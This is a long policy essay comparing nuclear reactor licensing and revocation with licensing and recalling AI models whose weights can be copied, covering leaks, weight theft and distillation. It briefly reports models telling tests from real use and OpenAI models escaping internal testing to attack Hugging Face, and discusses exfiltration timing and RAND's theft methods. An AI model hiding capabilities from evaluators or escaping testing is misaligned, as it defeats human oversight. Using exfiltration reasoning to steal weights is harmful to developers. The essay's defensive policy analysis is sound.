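# Licensing and Withdrawing AI Models Whose Weights Can Be Copied

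## Reactor licenses and model weights: what each one is

A license is a regulator's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, a company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, to run a nuclear power reactor, and the NRC can suspend or revoke it. Some researchers and policymakers want governments to license the most capable AI models too. An AI model is a file of numbers. Anyone who holds the file can copy it, and a copy works wherever there is hardware to run it. People could therefore still be using a model years after a government withdrew its license, which is hardly a problem with reactors.

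### What a reactor license covers

Peach Bottom is a nuclear station in York County, Pennsylvania, with two reactors on about 769 acres. The NRC's 2020 *Subsequent Renewed Facility Operating License* for Unit 2 allowed Exelon Generation Company to "possess, use, and operate" the reactor, and its co-owner PSEG Nuclear to possess it, at one "designated location" in that county. The license covered no other reactor or site. Constellation Energy Generation operates the unit today, and the license expires on August 8, 2053, according to the NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Unit 2*.

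To issue the license, the NRC had to find that Exelon was technically qualified to run the plant, that both companies were financially qualified, and that there was "reasonable assurance" that operation would not endanger the public. Under the license's conditions, Exelon could run the reactor at no more than 4,016 megawatts of heat, had to follow an NRC-approved security plan, and could hold only as much fuel as the reactor needed. Some conditions are very detailed. For example, when Exelon first raised the reactor's power under an earlier amendment, it had to stop the increase if fewer than two strain gauges were working at any of eight points on the main steam lines. The license is also subject to NRC rules and orders "now or hereafter in effect", so the agency can add requirements later, although it must follow a separate procedure to order certain changes to an existing plant.

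The NRC licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls as well as the plant itself. *Transfer of licenses*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations), bars anyone from transferring a reactor license, directly or through a change of control, without the NRC's written consent. The new holder must supply much the same evidence of its skills and finances as a first-time applicant. These reviews are routine, and the NRC counts more than 115 transfer applications since 1999.

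Inspectors can easily reach a nuclear plant because the NRC stations resident inspectors at reactor sites and sends others from its regional offices. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 1987 that these inspectors found thousands of safety violations each year, but that NRC headquarters did not combine the findings to look for trends.

### From an order to an empty site

When something is wrong, the NRC's main tool is an order. Under eCFR's *Orders*, the agency must state the violations or hazardous conditions it has found and the action it proposes, which may be to modify, suspend or revoke the license. The company has twenty days, unless the order sets another period, to answer under oath and demand a hearing if it wants one.

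A reactor could do serious harm in twenty days. If the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was willful, it can make the order effective immediately. The company may then ask the presiding officer, who conducts the hearing, to lift the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff have five days to reply. The presiding officer cannot pause the order in the meantime, and even a ruling in the company's favor has no effect until the commissioners act on it, so the reactor stays off during the challenge.

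Suspension stops the activity but leaves the license in existence, while revocation ends the license. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* lists grounds that include a material false statement in the application and the discovery of conditions that would have justified refusing the license. The second ground lets the NRC correct an approval that looked sound when granted. The NRC's *Retaking possession of special nuclear material* also allows the agency, when it revokes a license, to immediately retake all the special nuclear material the company holds, a legal category that covers plutonium and the enriched uranium in reactor fuel.

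Used fuel stays hot and radioactive after a plant shuts down, so somebody has to cool it and guard it. The last stage is decommissioning, in which the owner takes the plant out of service and cleans up the site until the NRC can release the land and terminate the license. This takes years, often decades. The NRC makes owners put money aside for it well in advance. As a condition of one transfer of Peach Bottom Unit 2, it required a trust fund of at least $71,250,231, and the trustee must give the agency thirty days' notice before paying anything out.

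The powers described above are those in the federal code as of mid-2026, and parts of this system may soon change. In *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, gHale (2026) reported in September that the NRC wants to rewrite its licensing and oversight rules for both existing plants and new applicants. In a letter that month, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations under revision and asked the agency to justify the changes. Licenses under the newer Part 53 are also subject to the NRC's rules and orders (eCFR, *Specific terms and conditions of licenses*).

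### Peach Bottom, 1987

In 1987, the NRC used its power to act at once against Peach Bottom, then run by Philadelphia Electric Company. Its main concern was the conduct of the staff rather than the machinery. On March 24, the agency's regional office received information that control room operators were sleeping on duty. On March 31, the NRC ordered the company to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already down for refueling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, and managers at several levels either knew or should have known. The order took effect as soon as it was issued, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's record of its own proceedings against the company.

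The order required both reactors to stay in cold shutdown until the NRC ordered otherwise, and the company had to produce a comprehensive plan for running the station safely before proposing to restart either one. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes the company's efforts to meet these terms. The company submitted its first plan in August 1987. In October the NRC staff put off further review because the company had not explained why it had been unable to find and fix its own problems. The company reorganized its nuclear operations that fall and submitted a new plan in two parts, in November 1987 and February 1988. Its chairman and its president retired in March, and in April the new management submitted a revision that traced nine problems cited in the order to four root causes.

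The NRC accepted the revised plan in October 1988 and sent a team in February 1989 to check whether the company was following it. The agency then lifted its restrictions in stages. In April, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the shutdown order, and the NRC's *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989), a letter dated April 26, allowed Unit 2 to run at up to 35 percent of full power so that the company could show that its changes worked in an operating plant. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine. The company had also retrained all the remaining operators and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. Unit 2 restarted on May 22, 1989, and Unit 3 on December 11, according to *Naughty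 and Nice Nuclear Nappers* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors the industry.

A regulator able to shut down a plant may still be slow to do so. An NRC inspector saw an operator apparently asleep at Peach Bottom in June 1985, but the shutdown came 21 months later. The agency had no written guidelines on which problems were bad enough to close a plant or on reopening one. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) judged the NRC's steps at Peach Bottom reasonable but asked for written restart criteria, which the agency adopted in March 1990. Once the NRC ordered the shutdown, though, the plant stayed closed until the agency was satisfied.

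The order could do this because there was only one Unit 3, inspectors knew where it was, and nobody could have moved it to another state to escape the order. The reactor also ran on a material that the government controls. A rival who stole the blueprints would still have needed years of conspicuous construction to build a copy. Radioactive material does sometimes leave a reactor site, but other rules cover that.

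### Weights, and where people run them

Almost none of this is true of an AI model. Developers train a modern model by feeding it enormous quantities of text or other data and gradually adjusting a long list of numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but the result is a file.

To run the model, someone loads the file into the memory of suitable chips, along with a program that does the arithmetic. The program turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This doesn't change the weights, so the model, unlike a reactor, never needs refueling. It does need electricity, and the largest models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has.

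Copying a model takes much less work than training it. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about 19 minutes. At the same speed, a model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes a little over two hours. The copy is identical to the original, which stays where it was.

A regulator's options for a model depend first on who holds its weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests over a network and get back answers. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can record or refuse it, close the customer's account, or replace the model overnight.

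An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, prefers this term to "open-source" because many developers who publish weights withhold their training data or full code. The weights matter most to a regulator because whoever has them can run the model privately and train it further, and further training is often enough to remove the developer's safeguards. Developers usually attach terms of use, but these are hard to enforce. The report cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited.

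A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model, or a thief can take them, but no one can make a published model hosted-only again.

### Revocation, withdrawal and recall

People use "pulling" a model loosely for at least three different acts. Revocation means that a regulator ends a permission it gave. Withdrawal means that the supplier stops supplying the model, by choice or under orders. Recall means getting back or disabling the copies already supplied.

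There is rarely any reason to distinguish the permission to run a reactor, the supply of power from it, and the reactor itself. Suppose the NRC had revoked Philadelphia Electric's license for Unit 3 in 1987 instead of suspending operation. That one order would have ended the company's permission, stopped the supply of power from the unit, and put the only Unit 3 in existence out of use. The NRC would not have had to track down the company's customers, who had received only electricity.

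A hosted model comes fairly close to this. If a regulator revokes the developer's permission to offer it and the developer complies, every customer loses access. No copies need to be recalled, because customers never had any. This holds only as long as the developer has kept the weights to itself.

A single order is not enough to withdraw an open-weight model. The regulator can revoke the permission, and the developer can take down the download page, which stops new users from getting the model there. Neither step affects copies people already have. Özcan and her co-authors write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A recall would have to reach every holder, and probably nobody has a list of them, because people who download a file can pass it on without telling anyone.

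This would matter less if regulators could count on finding a model's faults before release. Regulators could not do that with reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, licensed Peach Bottom Unit 2 in 1973, and the NRC shut the station in 1987 over its operators' conduct. With AI models, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. A regulator may well learn something after release that would have changed its decision.

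By then the three acts fall on different people: revocation on the license holder, withdrawal on whoever runs the download site or the servers, and recall on everyone with a copy. At Peach Bottom one company was in all three positions, and it could not keep the reactor running without a site, a staff and fuel that the NRC could take away. Someone with a downloaded model needs nothing more from the developer and may live in a country where the regulator has no authority.

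## How nuclear law handles material and knowledge that leave the site

Most people who hold radioactive material in the United States work in hospitals, factories or laboratories, or own a smoke detector. The NRC regulated 2,088 holders of materials licenses in fiscal 2023, according to its *Annual Report to the Commission on Licensee Performance* (2024), and 39 states regulate many more under agreements with the agency. A license for a plant like Peach Bottom is tied to a site, but the tie is much weaker or missing when regulators deal with things that move, land that is no longer licensed, and knowledge.

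### Smoke detectors

Many household smoke detectors work by using radiation from americium-241. Americium counts as byproduct material, a legal category that covers most radioactive substances made in reactors, and anyone holding it would normally need a license. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Gas and aerosol detectors containing byproduct material* exempts nearly everyone except manufacturers and first distributors. A household may own, use and give away a detector without a license, as long as the manufacturer or first distributor worked under one.

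The NRC therefore does its checking before the first sale. Under a companion section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the applicant must describe the detector's construction, its expected useful life, and how much radioactive material the company expects to distribute in detectors each year. The company must also test prototypes under both normal and severe conditions of handling, use and disposal, and estimate the doses people would receive. Some detectors will burn in house fires or be thrown in the trash, and the company has to show in advance that the result would be tolerable. According to the NRC's *License-Exempt Consumer Product Uses of Radioactive Material*, the agency exempts a product only if it poses no unreasonable risk. A separate exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations covers ionization smoke detectors with no more than one microcurie of americium, a tiny quantity.

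If the NRC revoked a smoke detector distributor's license, the company would have to stop selling, but people could lawfully keep the detectors they already had. The exemption depends on whether a company made or first transferred the detector in accordance with a license, and a later revocation doesn't change that. Since owners never registered, the NRC would have no list of them, and a recall would depend on people hearing about it and acting.

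### Industrial gauges

Factories use radioactive gauges to measure things like the thickness of a sheet or the level of liquid in a closed tank. These gauges can hold far more radioactive material than a smoke detector, so the NRC regulates the user as well as the supplier. It does this with a general license, which it grants by regulation to a whole class of people at once. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certain detecting, measuring, gauging, or controlling devices*, a business or institution becomes a licensee without applying, by acquiring a device from a licensed distributor.

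In most cases, a general licensee must test its device for leaks every six months. It must also report theft or loss, and it may not abandon the device. It can transfer the device to another general licensee only in narrow cases, chiefly when the device stays in use at the same location, as after the sale of a factory. Otherwise the device must go to someone with a specific license, such as the manufacturer or a waste broker, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About General Licenses*. A general licensee may not keep an unused device for more than two years, unless the device is on standby and the licensee checks its inventory every quarter. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (2000) that it set this limit because people forget devices they aren't using and often keep them only to avoid paying for disposal.

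The general license dates from 1959, but for decades regulators did little to check whether holders followed the rules. By 2000 about 40,000 licensees held some 600,000 devices, and the NRC had not contacted or inspected them regularly because it considered the risk small. Many holders did not know what the rules required. Some gauges ended up in scrap metal, and steel mills accidentally melted them, contaminating the mills, the steel and the waste. The NRC had earlier proposed requiring holders to answer its questions, but it lacked the resources to carry this out (NRC 1998). The 2000 rule added an annual registration, in which holders check each device in person, but only for higher-risk devices. The NRC expected it to cover about 4,300 licensees.

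The NRC can revoke one company's permission under a general license. After that, an inspector can find the company's registered gauges, because each has a serial number, an address and a named person responsible for it, and make sure that they go to someone licensed to take them. This does not work for gauges that the company has already lost or that have been stolen.

No official count covers lost gauges alone, but the figures for all radioactive sources give some idea. Licensees usually recover the more dangerous sources. *Nuclear Material Events Database Annual Report* (Smith, Huntsman and Sant, 2015), written for the NRC, counted eight losses in fiscal 2014 among the three most hazardous of five international categories, and licensees recovered all eight. One was a radiography device, used to X-ray metal parts, that somebody had left on the bumper of a truck before it drove off. Weaker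 sources are harder to recover. Canadian licensees lost eight of them in six events in 2025, including four inside two stolen portable gauges, and the CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator, recorded no recoveries.

The NRC found a statistically significant fall in lost, abandoned and stolen material in the United States over the ten years to fiscal 2023, although that year's most serious events included two thefts of radiography cameras. Small losses still happen. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 13, 2026* lists eight exit signs, lit by radioactive tritium gas, that a license holder in Denver could not find. Users of such signs hold a general license but do not have to register. The GAO has warned that some licensees keep sources past their useful lives, which makes the sources more likely to end up without an owner.

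The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recorded 4,626 incidents of material out of regulatory control between 1993 and 2025. Of these, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, the news agency NucNet reported. Almost 55 percent of the thefts happened during transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59 percent of those cases, or roughly 240. Most of the lost or stolen material came from industrial, analytical or medical sources, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The IAEA (2025) linked three of the 147 incidents that countries reported in 2024 to likely trafficking or malicious use.

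### Land after the license ends

At the end of decommissioning, the NRC can permanently give up control of the land and allow any use of it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological Criteria for License Termination* allows this only if the remaining radioactivity would expose an average member of the most exposed group to no more than 25 millirem a year above natural background, including any dose from groundwater. Natural background gives the average American about 300 millirem a year. The owner must also reduce the dose as far below 25 millirem as is reasonably achievable, taking into account harm from the cleanup itself, such as deaths in traffic accidents while hauling waste. The dose calculation must cover the next 1,000 years.

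After termination nobody holds a license, so the NRC has nothing to revoke. It can still require more cleanup, but only if new information leads it to determine both that the site did not meet the criteria and that the remaining radioactivity could pose a significant threat to public health and safety. If researchers discovered next year that 25 millirem does much more harm than anyone had thought, a site that really was under the limit would still have met the criteria, so on the rule's wording the discovery would not be enough to reopen the case.

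That gives owners and buyers a good deal of certainty. The NRC can offer it because radioactivity declines with time and the land stays in place, so contractors can go back and dig if the agency made a mistake.

Some sites cannot sensibly get down to 25 millirem without restrictions. Their owners may ask the NRC to end the license on condition that legally enforceable controls limit how the land is used. The owner must provide enough money for an independent party to maintain the site, and must show that if the controls failed, the dose would not exceed 100 millirem a year, or 500 in difficult cases where someone rechecks the site at least every five years. A regulator could similarly judge an open-weight model by testing it after removing the developer's safeguards.

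### Bomb designs and nuclear know-how

The Atomic Energy Act also covers information. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, or on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. People often call such data "born secret" because, on the government's reading, it is Restricted Data from the moment someone works it out, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. The government controls access by giving clearances to individuals. Cancelling a clearance ends a person's access but doesn't remove what they already know.

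*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. It traces nuclear secrecy to physicists, who began withholding papers before the government required it. One withheld paper reported that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction keeps going. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Withholding the paper was valuable because the Germans did not yet have the correct result.

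Rules known as Part 810 control unclassified nuclear know-how. American companies need the Department of Energy's authorization to help foreign nuclear programs or transfer nuclear technology abroad. A general authorization covers many kinds of transfer to a list of approved countries, and the rest need specific approval from the secretary of energy. Sharing technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as a transfer. The secretary can revoke an authorization to stop further transfers, but foreign engineers keep the drawings and training they have already received. Part 810 exempts publicly available information, so the rules no longer restrict technology once someone has lawfully published it.

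The government's best-known attempt to stop a publication under the act came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced the design together from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred the magazine from publishing it. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

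The magazine appealed. Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, wrote a long letter with similar information and sent copies to several newspapers. On September 15 the government obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian*, a student paper in Berkeley, from printing it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection* published the letter. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. The appeals court therefore never decided whether the ban had violated the right to free speech, a question that AI licensing also raises.

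The people named in Warren's order had obeyed it for six months. The order did not bind Hansen, who was not a party to the case, and by the time the government learned who had his letter, there were too many copies to stop.

### The closest match to published weights

Morland's article is the closest of these to a published model. Anyone could copy it for almost nothing, and once a newspaper had printed the same information, an order against the magazine was pointless. But a license to publish weights would look more like the one for smoke detectors, where the regulator examines the product once, licenses the supplier and does not regulate users. Both comparisons are imperfect, and weights are harder to control than either the article or smoke detectors.

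If the NRC stopped all distribution of smoke detectors, the number in use would fall as old ones wore out, and within a couple of decades few working detectors would remain. Model weights don't wear out, and anyone who has them can make more copies. The law on detectors also relies on each one containing very little americium, which limits the harm that any owner can do. Owners can't make the americium more potent, whereas someone with a model's weights can train it further.

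A bomb design can be copied as easily as model weights, but a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and an industry to work with it. Governments guard those materials closely. Mark and Scher point out that nine countries have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicized reports of anyone else having one. They suggest that secrecy may partly explain this. The *Progressive* case suggests that the scarcity of the material matters more, since the basic design has been public since 1979 and no private group is known to have built a bomb.

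Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only computing power to run it. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material, but the comparison fits training better than use, because running a copy takes far fewer chips. Unlike plutonium, the hardware to run even the largest open-weight models can be rented by the hour from cloud companies.

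## How copies of a model get out of their developer's control

Running a model is cheap compared with training it. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, which it released in 2023. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that running a leading model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), or about 750 words.

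How the weights got out determines who has copies and whether a regulator could find them.

### Publication

Developers often publish weights on purpose. In July 2026, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) called the largest open-weight model ever released. Other companies then build on published weights. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that its latest product used an open model from Moonshot (O'Brien, 2026). Copies can therefore end up in products whose users have never heard of the original model.

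RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value after the model is published. Security spending therefore protects a model only until its developer decides to publish it.

### Leaks by people who had permission

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, on March 3, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread quickly through torrents, according to CyberScoop. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

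A Meta spokesperson said the company shares models like LLaMA with researchers to help evaluate them. Meta later tried to get some copies taken down. Its approval process had let it choose the first recipients, but not who got copies after them.

The second leak came from a customer. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users found that it came close to GPT-4 on at least one test. The files were quantized, meaning each weight was stored with fewer digits so that the model took up less space and ran on cheaper hardware. Within days, another user had converted it back to the larger format.

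Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, then confirmed that the model was his company's and said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" but didn't publicly ask Hugging Face to remove the files, which were still up when VentureBeat reported the story. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was an old one that it had built by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

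Mensch also said that the leaked copy was watermarked. A watermark can help a company work out whose copy leaked, but it doesn't stop the copy from running. According to RAND, at least one of the two leaks, and arguably both, was an irreversible loss of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

### Copies with cloud partners and customers

Developers of hosted models also place copies with other companies to reach more customers. Many large firms would rather buy AI through a cloud provider they already use than put a new supplier through procurement and risk reviews. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that Mistral gained about 1,000 customers almost at once when it offered a model through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

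Copies held by a developer's partners are easier to deal with than leaked ones, because the developer knows which partners have them and can use its contracts to make them stop using the model. A regulator withdrawing the model would have to make sure the order reached every partner, including those in other countries, but it could at least get a complete list of them.

Each extra copy gives a thief another target. RAND's list of ways that attackers could reach a model's weights includes less secure additional copies, vendors with access, and devices at other locations. In *Security*, a talk on protecting weights published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI companies still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though they are moving toward keeping them only in data centers.

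Most people who work with a model don't need a copy of its weights. RAND suggests restricted interfaces that let staff run the model but not copy all of its weights. These would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, since Meta had chosen to give researchers the weights.

### Theft and the five security levels

For its study of theft, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights or help someone steal them, in nine categories. Many are familiar to any company's security staff, such as cracking passwords, tricking employees, and exploiting software that has not been updated. Others involve bribing or blackmailing staff, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with equipment from a supplier, or picking up signals that leak from hardware. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover.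 RAND found that attackers had used the vast majority of these methods in the real world. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND's experts then scored the feasibility of each method for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The classes are amateurs, skilled professionals looking for easy targets, crime syndicates and insiders, the standard operations of leading state agencies, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The protection needed to stop each class defines a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. RAND generally assigned a defensive measure to the lowest level at which the attack it blocks becomes feasible, meaning a score above 1. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond the first three classes but feasible for states, so a developer needs defenses against them only at SL4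 and SL5.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about insiders being a significant risk, but much less about what states can do. RAND thinks its scores may be too low, partly because several national security experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

This makes it hard to know whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but that case concerned know-how rather than weights. A thief who copies weights has little reason to announce it, and the company might never notice, whereas a reactor operator is much less likely to miss stolen fuel.

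Outsiders also have trouble finding out which security level a developer meets. The speaker in *Security* said that companies' levels were not public and offered a personal estimate instead. In 2026 RAND adapted its levels to the know-how behind AI systems, some of which an employee can pass on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that most leading developers might already be taking the measures that the lower levels require. That gives a regulator little to rely on, and the lower levels are not meant to stop attacks by states. The NRC approves a reactor's security plan and sends inspectors to the plant, and an AI regulator would probably need similar powers to find out what protection a company has.

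A model could in principle also copy its own weights to outside machines. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI models got out of internal testing in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, although that is not the same as copying themselves.

### How long it takes to send the file

A thief who steals a model's weights over a network has to transfer a large file. The transfer time in seconds is the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. At one byte (eight bits) per weight, a model with a trillion weights is a one-terabyte file, which takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

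The developer can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold them. The table shows how long a transfer would take if the thief could use the whole allowance.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | 1 trillion weights, 8 bits each (1 terabyte) | 1 trillion weights, 4 bits each (500 gigabytes) | 70 billion weights, 4 bits each (35 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
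| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 5 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 47 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 7.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 3.2 days |

A tight limit on outgoing traffic is practical for a model that produces text, because text takes up little space. A token of English is around four characters, or 32 bits. A group of servers that writes 100,000 tokens a second for customers therefore sends only 3.2 megabits per second, and the developer could set the limit at 10. A thief who used all the spare capacity would need about two weeks to take the one-terabyte file, and outgoing traffic would triple, which the developer ought to notice. A thief who tried to hide by adding only a tenth to normal traffic would need more than nine months, and by then the developer might well have replaced the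 model.

Limits on network traffic offer less protection in other cases. Servers that produce video need much higher limits. Small models get out quickly even under tight limits, and a thief who can quantize the weights before sending them cuts the transfer time by half or more. Developers also have to move weights between data centers, so they need a fast route, which an attacker may find. These limits also can't stop an employee who can plug in a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive, which is one reason RAND's higher security levels have to cover people and buildings as well as networks.

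### Distillation

Traffic limits also do not stop distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The distiller sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, records the answers, and trains its own model, called the student, to give similar ones. The distiller can also ask the teacher to write out the reasoning behind an answer or to grade the student's work. The student has different weights from the teacher and may be a different size, but it gains some of the teacher's abilities.

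The distiller takes only answers, which the developer sends out as part of its normal business. The answers also amount to little data. At 1,000 words each, 16 million of them would fill a little under 100 gigabytes, about a tenth of the one-terabyte file.

Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation by competitors is disputed. Most leading developers' terms of use forbid customers from using the models' answers to train rival models. According to Just Security, as early as 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service.

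The accusations became much more specific in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and said that the companies had used resellers, who spread requests across Anthropic's own service and third-party clouds. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

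In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model at the time, to build Kimi K3. That accusation fed a wider dispute over whether Americans should use Chinese open-weight models.

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies said that the distillation campaigns went back to at least late 2024 and had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also said that DeepSeek's famously low training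 cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had obtained through distillation. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's post. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six in the advisory answered requests for comment. The most direct reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who noted in July that Fable 5 "went public on July 1" and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quoted experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output.

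Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot had about five weeks. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had been collecting answers from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, so their case does not depend on Fable 5 alone. Xian may still be right that Moonshot could not have built most of K3 from Fable 5's answers.

In July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US government acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

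Both governments have called distillation legitimate. The American agencies did so while objecting to the fake accounts, the resellers and the efforts to get around developers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The evidence on those points is fairly specific. Anthropic said it had matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. But outsiders cannot check its logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

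There is less evidence that distillation explains how good the Chinese models are. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT. That same week, British and American government testers found that K3's hacking abilities were well below those of other leading models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. So if Moonshot did distill Fable 5, it didn't copy all of that model's abilities.

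Developers can make distillation harder, but they probably can't prevent it while they sell access to the public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compared finding unauthorized distillation among legitimate requests to looking for needles in a haystack, O'Brien reported. A large business customer can look much like a distiller. The agencies suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that honest customers caught by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

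A regulator could stop further distillation of a hosted model by ordering its developer to withdraw it. Student models already trained on its outputs would keep working, and their developers might be in other countries. If one of those developers had published its student's weights, as Moonshot did with K3, anyone could download a model with some of the hosted model's abilities, even though the hosted model's weights had never left its developer's servers.

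## What happened when released models were withdrawn

Developers and platforms have taken down downloadable models several times, usually without a government order. These cases are the best available evidence of what withdrawing an open-weight model achieves. They are weaker evidence of what a recall would achieve, because the companies mostly deleted their own pages, and there is little sign that they tried to get other people's copies deleted.

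### WizardLM-2

On April 15, 2024, a team from Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it within hours. According to Android Authority, the team explained the next day that it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or hateful output that Microsoft required before release.

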